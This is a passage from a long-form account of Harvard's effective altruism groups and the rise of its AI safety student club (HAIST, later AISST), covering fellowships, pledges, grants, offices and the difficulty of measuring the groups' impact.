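That fall the College group did the opposite and launched the Arete Fellowship, an introductory discussion group that nearly all of its first fellows finished. Finishing the fellowship doesn't show that it shaped anyone's choice of career, but it suggests that the advice was too sweeping. The other idea has held up better. The law school group was already running an AI safety reading group in 2018.

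A former co-president of Cambridge's EA group defended nearly the opposite approach. Cambridge had a formal committee of more than 40 people, which ran about eight events a week. The former co-president roughly estimated that between a tenth and a fifth of committee members became Core EAs, or four to eight people from one year's committee. The Oxford organizer thought such committees attracted people who would do menial tasks for the prestige. O'Keefe set no numerical target for Harvard, so there's no way to tell which approach would have produced more of the people he wanted.

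Another commenter worried that EA's views on recruiting followed fashion. When EA had few people, the commenter said, everyone repeated that recruiting was many times better than direct work, and once it had more, everyone said that quality beats quantity. People can keep repeating such slogans after the shortage that justified them has ended. O'Keefe's argument had the same weakness, because it depended on what organizations needed at the time 80,000 Hours surveyed them.

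### Elmore's objection

Holly Elmore, who helped lead the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences group, commented on a draft of the plan. Concentrating on a small core seemed to her "to make EA into a secret society". She was open to the idea, but something about it made her uncomfortable.

Her alternative was to promote EA throughout Harvard. She guessed that this would raise EA's standing among influential people, get students used to the idea of giving more, and turn up more potential Core EAs anyway. She remembered Harvard's groups being strongest when they did a lot in public and also supported their core organizers privately. Public projects gave those organizers something more immediately altruistic to do than plan their own careers.

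O'Keefe largely agreed. He didn't want to give up public work and accepted that it was good for morale, but still thought it was less valuable than developing Core EAs. This mostly doesn't answer her practical point. If a group finds committed people through public events, cutting those events eventually leaves it with fewer people to develop, so the two activities can't be ranked separately.

Elmore also asked whether the group would just be a feeder for EA organizations. O'Keefe replied that a Core EA didn't have to pursue one of the careers that 80,000 Hours ranked highest. Student organizers got to know people better than a national advice service could, so they might be well placed to suggest something less orthodox.

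### The Agathon Career Fellowship

Elmore had a chance to try this in fall 2018, when she, Chris Bakerlee and Elliot Glazer ran Harvard's first EA career course. Bakerlee wrote most of the curriculum and took the course's name from "agathon," a word in Plato's *Republic* that means something like the highest good. The organizers also thought the name would look good on a resume.

According to Elmore, 44 graduate students applied and 15 became fellows. Applicants had to name an issue on which they had a strong opinion, then write the opposing case as though they believed it. The organizers first agreed on whom to definitely accept or reject, then chose from the "maybe" pile to balance the class by school, field and degree.

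Baron and Beal gave different figures, a class of 17 and an acceptance rate of 43%. Since 43% of 44 is about 19, perhaps 19 students got offers, 17 started and 15 stayed. This is a guess, though Elmore mentioned that one fellow left after the first meeting because the material was too basic.

The fellows met on four consecutive Mondays. In the first three meetings, they went through the 80,000 Hours career guide, including how to compare problems and how to build skills useful in many jobs. In the fourth, they sat in threes and spent 20 minutes on each person's career. Each fellow could then talk with an organizer for half an hour. CEA gave $800, which paid for vegan dinners at $200 a meeting, or about $53 per fellow for the whole course.

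Seven of the 15 fellows filled out the exit survey and rated the course highly, and five answered a follow-up. One had realized during the course that they wouldn't regret finishing a PhD and then leaving academia, and was looking at other fields. Another had been deciding whether to stay in financial regulation, and took a job applying behavioral science to government decisions. A third still didn't know what to do but felt recommitted to having as much impact as possible.

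That is nominally two career changes for $800, far less per change than the Essex Woods retreat cost. But the $800 leaves out the three organizers' unpaid time, and the second fellow was already leaning strongly toward the new field. Nobody knows what happened to most of the other fellows. When a reader asked about the low response rate, Elmore vaguely remembered setting aside time for the survey at the end of a disorderly last meeting.

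Elmore judged the course more harshly than the fellows did. It had been advertised as help in finding the right career for each person, but the sessions soon turned to doing the most good and to 80,000 Hours' priority careers. The guide linked the two with the claim that helping others is what makes people happy. This had made sense to the organizers when they read it, but in front of the class it sounded like a convenient assertion, and Elmore felt she was "selling a bill of goods".

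The guide also suited undergraduates better than graduate students, who had longer work histories and more attachments. It offered little to anyone who couldn't or wouldn't take a priority path. The organizers had promised to put the fellows' own priorities first and did so, which made the guide an awkward fit for the course. Elmore said that if she ran the course again, she would advertise it as help in finding a career that does a lot of good.

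She concluded that student groups should serve their members and build a community, and that recruiting promising people for priority careers didn't fit that purpose. This was a more basic disagreement with O'Keefe's plan than the one in her earlier comment on the draft.

### The law school's pledge

The law school group began by raising donations. In summer 2015 it ran the first "2L Pledge", in which second-year students promised part of their summer pay to charity. The Harvard Law Record's *Harvard 2Ls Donate Over $10,000 to Charity in "2L Pledge"* reported that over 10% of the class signed up and that participants gave $387 on average. Students could choose any charity, so the money went to Amnesty International and legal aid as well as malaria nets.

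The drive later became HLS Gives, which asked students to give at least 1% of their income. HLS Effective Altruism now steered undecided students toward One for the World, a partner organization that passes donations to charities with strong evidence behind them. At one point the group had more than $27,000 in summer pledges. In *Beyond Charity*, written while he was the group's president, O'Keefe called the drive its main annual event but denied that the group cared only about money.

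A critic in the student newspaper called the pledge a symbolic penance for students who felt guilty about not doing enough. The critic worried about moral licensing, where doing one good thing makes people feel free to skip others. In *Indulge Us*, published in the Harvard Law Record, the group replied that the share of graduates joining law firms had hardly changed in years, so the pledge probably wasn't changing many careers and might as well send some of the firms' money to poor people.

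That defense is reasonable, but it also helps explain why O'Keefe wanted to do less pledge work. If the pledge didn't change people's careers, it missed what he considered most valuable. The survey valued three years of a junior employee's work at $250,000, so $27,000 was worth about four months of that work.

He didn't want to drop pledges altogether. His approach was new, and a sudden break could damage relations with organizations that had supported the groups. He had also become a Core EA after first getting interested in pledges for global poverty.

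### From effective altruism to AI law

The law school group was still active in spring 2023, when Scott and Wall-Feng listed it alongside the groups at the College and the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences. It has probably stopped since. Its website is still up, but Harvard Law School's current directory of student organizations has no entry under "Effective Altruism". The directory lists an Artificial Intelligence Association, which students established in 2024, according to the Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Student Association.

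The older group's most lasting result may be the Legal Priorities Project, a research organization that traced its own origin to the law school's EA group in fall 2018, the semester of O'Keefe's plan. It set out to study how law could protect future generations, with AI as one of four topics, and by 2022 it was spending about $1.1 million a year. It has since become the Institute for Law & AI, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*.

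The launch announcement named Christoph Winter as leader and O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett as the rest of the founding team. GovAI's *Cullen O'Keefe* lists him more modestly as a founding advisor, which may be closer to his role, since he had joined OpenAI in August 2019 and the project started late that year. He is now the institute's managing director of research, according to LawAI's *Cullen O'Keefe*.

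The AI association tells its members that the institute's founders met as students at the law school. In October 2026, the association's program included a discussion of AI incident reporting with Mackenzie Arnold, a managing director at the institute.

The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* lists three items under "Start here": a guide to careers in AI policy, a one-to-one talk with the association's leaders (much as Flidr and Aung would have advised), and the introductory fellowship run by the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). Harvard students founded AISST in 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team.

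## Building AI safety programs

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) grew out of a semester in which EA organizers at Harvard focused on existential risk. They gave away copies of *The Precipice*, ran reading groups and held weekly dinners. In spring 2022 two undergraduates, Xander Davies and Fiona Pollack, started HAIST as a separate club for students who had shown an interest in AI. Levin and Jurkovic helped, and Davies said the club wouldn't have happened without Levin, Jurkovic and Pollack.

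Davies had begun machine learning research and come across arguments that more powerful AI could be dangerous. He told The Harvard Crimson that he wanted to create the community he wished he'd had when he first got interested. In an interview with Scott and Wall-Feng, he said that he didn't think the AI of the time was about to destroy humanity, but that nobody could reliably stop a model from doing things its developers had tried to rule out.

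### A club about research

HAIST's founders wanted undergraduates to consider careers in technical AI safety, especially in alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They kept HAIST separate from the EA groups so that it could have one clear mission and take in students with other motives. Someone could join out of interest in the problems, without any particular view about charity.

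For the same reason, the website and meetings had a lot about research and little about human extinction. The founders thought this would teach useful skills, make the club more credible and improve the mood, since members would be working on a frightening problem instead of just talking about it. The choice was sensible if existential risk puts newcomers off, as Kuhn's Giving Game suggested. But HAIST's first semester can't show how well the technical pitch works on newcomers, because the organizers recruited by emailing people they already knew were interested, nearly all of whom joined.

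HAIST admitted only students who were considering a career in alignment. By the summer it had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety, which was roughly what the entry requirement guaranteed. The requirement also meant that everyone took the subject seriously, and Davies advised other universities to set a similar requirement even if they had to start with about five people.

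HAIST met over dinner on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30. Members spent around half the time silently reading that week's papers, mostly from printed copies, and then discussed them. Because they read during the meeting, everyone had always done the reading and nobody had homework. The organizers could plan a useful meeting just by choosing some papers, but only because a few of them already knew the field. By 2025 the Arete Fellowship used much the same format.

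Davies guessed that a fair amount of the club's success came from small things. He messaged most members before most meetings, asked them to tell him if they couldn't come, and made sure the food was good. He thought guest lectures were fun but unnecessary, though they did show newer members that AI safety researchers really exist.

### Fall 2022

That fall HAIST partnered with a new sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). Sam Marks organized an introductory course for both universities, adapted from one by Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI. More than 230 people applied, and about 130 enrolled in 13 sections. About 60 (46%) were still attending near the end of the semester.

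The organizers had advertised in advanced math and computer science classes, with different wording for each audience, and asked students in those circles to message their friends directly. They presented alignment as an unusual technical problem that also happened to be extremely important. The 230 applications came in before ChatGPT's release at the end of November, so ChatGPT can't explain them. The applications are much better evidence than the first semester that the technical pitch worked, although free dinners and friends' recommendations probably helped too.

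HAIST's course lost more than half of its participants, which looks bad compared with the first Arete cohorts, in which 43 of 45 fellows finished. HAIST's course was more demanding, with ten two-hour meetings, and some of the participants were graduate students and postdocs with many other commitments. But heavy losses weren't inevitable, since 14 of the 15 people who started the groups' smaller AI governance course were still attending.

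The organizers put a lot of effort into the teaching. All but one of the discussion leaders had done research on their group's topic. If the sections that met early in the week didn't get much out of a reading, the organizers replaced it for the later sections. They sometimes gave sections different readings to see which worked better.

More than a dozen organizers each spent over ten hours a week on all of this, and several worked nearly full time. The two groups also ran two retreats for 85 people, weekly socials and talks by outside researchers. Few student clubs could do as much, and the organizers advised smaller groups to get one or two programs right before expanding.

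The organizers acknowledged several problems. The introductory course took up most of their time, although they had meant to spend more of it on programming skills and research. A program pairing 20 students with research mentors didn't start until late October, so most of those students did little research that term. One organizer thought the program was mainly useful for learning and had told students that some projects probably wouldn't help with alignment. Experienced members had too little to do, particularly at MIT, and organizers often didn't know who was responsible for what.

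MIT's programs also lost more people than Harvard's. The organizers suspected this was because of the late start, the lack of an office, fewer groups of friends taking part together, and perhaps a dislike of reading groups among MIT students.

Many participants said their favorite readings were those on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. These came in weeks seven and eight, after many other participants had quit, and the organizers planned to move them earlier. The change may help less than they hoped, because the people who praised these readings had stayed long enough to reach them, and those who left early might not have liked them as much.

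### The risk of speeding AI up

HAIST's founders acknowledged that the club could do harm. Students who discovered AI through it might go on to help build dangerous systems. The club could also speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can), or lead more people at Harvard to think about it, with unpredictable results. The founders said they were working to reduce the risk of speeding up AI.

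They probably couldn't remove the risk altogether, because someone who learns to train and analyze neural networks can use the same skills to make them more powerful. Admitting only people who were considering alignment careers offered some protection, but students can change their minds, and the fall course reached far more people than the original club.

Max Nadeau, then the deputy director, told The Harvard Crimson that economic or military competition could push organizations to release dangerous models early, even when their leaders recognized the risk. The club trains people for those organizations, so its graduates may strengthen them more than they change them.

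### Offices and grants

Some of HAIST's funding was originally meant for EA. Pollack told Scott and Wall-Feng that, with Open Philanthropy's approval, she had spent about $14,000 of her $75,000 organizing grant on the AI group. Software cost $7,200, and most of the rest paid for accommodation at a workshop with the MIT group. By then she had stopped organizing for the EA group.

Davies was one of three Harvard students who received Open Philanthropy's organizer fellowships in fall 2022. The program gave $3.1 million to 116 people, an average of about $27,000, but the three students' amounts aren't public. Davies thought of his fellowship as an hourly wage because he had quit other jobs to build up HAIST.

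Open Philanthropy then paid for offices and staff, increasingly through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, the nonprofit Levin had co-founded to support AI safety work at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere:

- $250,000 to rent and refurbish a temporary HAIST office for one year, according to Open Philanthropy.
- $151,678 to lease office space for HAIST, probably in March 2023, also according to Open Philanthropy.
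- $550,000 in November 2023 for education and outreach to Harvard students, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023). Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.
- $1,170,000 in October 2024 for the running costs of both the Harvard and MIT groups, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024).

These grants total about $2.1 million, including MIT's share of the last one, compared with the $800 that paid for the Agathon course.

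The organizers thought the office was worth it. Members used it to work, meet and get to know the people taking the introductory course, while MIT's groups had to move between classrooms.

A plan for a much larger office failed. *Do you want to work in the new Boston EA office* (Ahmid and Michel, May 2022) described a space in Harvard Square with one area for student outreach and another, probably on a different floor, for about 40 professionals. Levin and Jurkovic were among the project's volunteers. When people suggested names for the office, Levin advised leaving out "EA" because a nice central office would invite accusations of hypocrisy.

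That August, Open Philanthropy recommended $8,875,000 for the five-year lease and refurbishment of an office with room for around 50 people, or about $35,500 per person per year. After CEA had signed the lease and begun preparing the space, Open Philanthropy told it that the grant was under review. Levin told Scott and Wall-Feng in spring 2023 that CEA was trying to sublet the office to get the money back.

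The grant records complicate his account, because Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* (2023) lists another $7,644,020 for the same office in April 2023. The recipient was also the same organization, which had changed its name between the two grants (Open Philanthropy, 2023). If the second grant was additional, the total was about $16.5 million, which seems far too much for an office the tenant was trying to get rid of. More likely, the second grant replaced the first and was about $1.2 million smaller.

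Either way, the students didn't get their space. When someone asked for news in June 2024, Ahmid replied that it "didn't pan out, unfortunately". It's unclear how much of the money CEA recovered. HAIST's temporary office had cost far less and hadn't required a five-year lease.

### Whether the College group moved too

The College group had no AI safety program of its own. Many of its members also worked with HAIST, but HAIST wasn't an EA organization, so its growth doesn't by itself show that the College group turned toward AI.

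Huml, one of the College group's four board members by spring 2023, nonetheless told Scott and Wall-Feng that when Huml joined, the group "was only focused on longtermism and AI." Jurkovic said the club tried to present every problem fairly. The introductory course didn't cover longtermism until week five, which supports his account.

Huml and Jurkovic may both have been right, because the course could be balanced while the members leaned toward AI. Huml was also remembering fall 2022, when the AI groups were enrolling 130 people and running retreats. A student could easily have felt then that everything was about AI, even though the College group wasn't responsible for most of the AI activity.

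In a July 2022 forum comment, Jurkovic assumed a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2045 and at least a 10% chance of dying if it came. He concluded that AI might soon be about as likely to kill an American student as a car accident or suicide, at around 1 in 6,000. He didn't show the calculation. His two assumptions multiply to at least 5%, or about 1 in 460 a year if spread evenly over 23 years, so he must have expected most of the danger to come later. A president with these views could still run a balanced course, but he would probably talk about AI often with his friends.

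There is also some evidence that priorities changed over time. Kuhn's fellows raised money for GiveWell's charities, whereas Huml found no major global health initiative. The change was gradual, since students were already volunteering for the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and O'Keefe's 2018 plan for the university-wide group had a longtermist framing. Nobody counted how many members worked on each cause in any of those years, so it's impossible to say how far the College group's priorities moved.

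Harvard EA may since have moved partly back toward other causes. Huml went on to run global health projects, and three of the five areas in the group's current research program, the Impact Research Initiative, aren't about AI. But the program would still be mostly about AI if most of its small teams chose the other two areas.

### AISST by 2026

HAIST had become the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) by March 2024, when Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* profiled Naomi Bashkansky, one of its leaders. Gabriel Wu was then director, and the group had about 60 members and was still hoping for official recognition from Harvard. A year earlier it had 35 members, including Stephen Casper, who had written the original Arete course. AISST later counted around 95 members across six Harvard schools, probably in spring 2025.

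Students now usually must finish an introductory course before applying for membership, and AISST says its bar for admission is high. Members get weekly research discussions, talks by professors and AI researchers, and access to the office at any hour.

The technical course lasts eight weeks. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, it covers forecasts of AI progress, how developers train language models, why good training might still produce bad behavior, interpretability, and current plans for making very capable AI safe. Applicants should know the basics of machine learning.

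The policy course requires no such background. Students discuss whether to pause AI development, let the United States dominate it or pursue it through international cooperation, and topics such as liability and chip export controls, according to AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*. Each course has drawn more than 100 applicants at a time and accepted about half.

Both courses keep the 2022 format of two-hour meetings with lunch or dinner. When AISST also offered them online in summer 2025, it cut the meetings to an hour and asked people to read for an hour beforehand. This brought back the homework problem that the founders had solved.

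AISST has also built ties with the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research center on the internet and society. The center's handout *Get Involved @ BKC* (2025) lists the group among the ways for students to take part. Open Philanthropy recommended $140,000 for a three-day conference on artificial general intelligence that AISST members were organizing with the center, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2025).

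The partnership with MIT has also continued. In fall 2026, according to MAIA's *Get Involved*, MAIA was sending its students to AISST's policy course, and the two groups still held a joint retreat every semester. AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* reports that the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative planned a nine-week research program in summer 2026 for 30 people, each with a $10,000 stipend.

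AISST is no longer the only place at Harvard to study AI safety. Wu told Harvard Magazine in 2024 that no Harvard class addressed AI safety the way the group thought of it. By fall 2025 the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has been a guest at AISST, was teaching one. The fall 2026 version of Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) included interpretability, regulation, biosecurity and a question-and-answer session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Students can now get course credit for much of what HAIST once had to teach over dinner, although Barak's course is also selective.

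### Judging the groups by their alumni

MAIA lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and the US government's AI standards center among the places where its members and alumni have worked, and AISST shows its alumni's employers on its home page. AISST (2024) counted more than 24 papers and policy works its members had released since June 2024.

But the groups chose these people partly because they were likely to do well. A typical AISST member knew some machine learning, applied for a course that rejected about half its applicants, finished it, and met a high bar for membership. Many such students would have found good jobs in AI anyway, and some would have gone into safety. Members spent the summer of the 24 papers in San Francisco, London, Washington and other cities, so other organizations probably deserve some of the credit.

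An alumni list can be misleading, as Levin's case shows. According to his tlevin profile, he directed governance programs at HAIST and MIT's group before he joined Open Philanthropy. But a retreat had already turned him toward such work, so HAIST doesn't deserve much credit for the direction of his career. Open Philanthropy had also funded the groups he worked for, so its decision to hire him isn't independent evidence that they were effective.

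Wu's story is more informative because he could describe his original plan, a conversation about it and how the plan changed. He remembered telling Bashkansky that he couldn't see himself leaving his path toward academia. She replied that, as one of the few people able to make a difference, he had a duty to do so even if academia would be more comfortable. By March 2024 he was planning a career in AI safety, though something else might eventually have persuaded him.

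AISST could learn more about its effects by following accepted and rejected applicants for a few years and comparing those who barely got in with those who barely missed. Better still, it could choose among borderline applicants by lottery, so that the two groups would differ only by chance. Some of the rejected students would presumably take MIT's course or Barak's instead, so the comparison would show what AISST adds to the other options now available.
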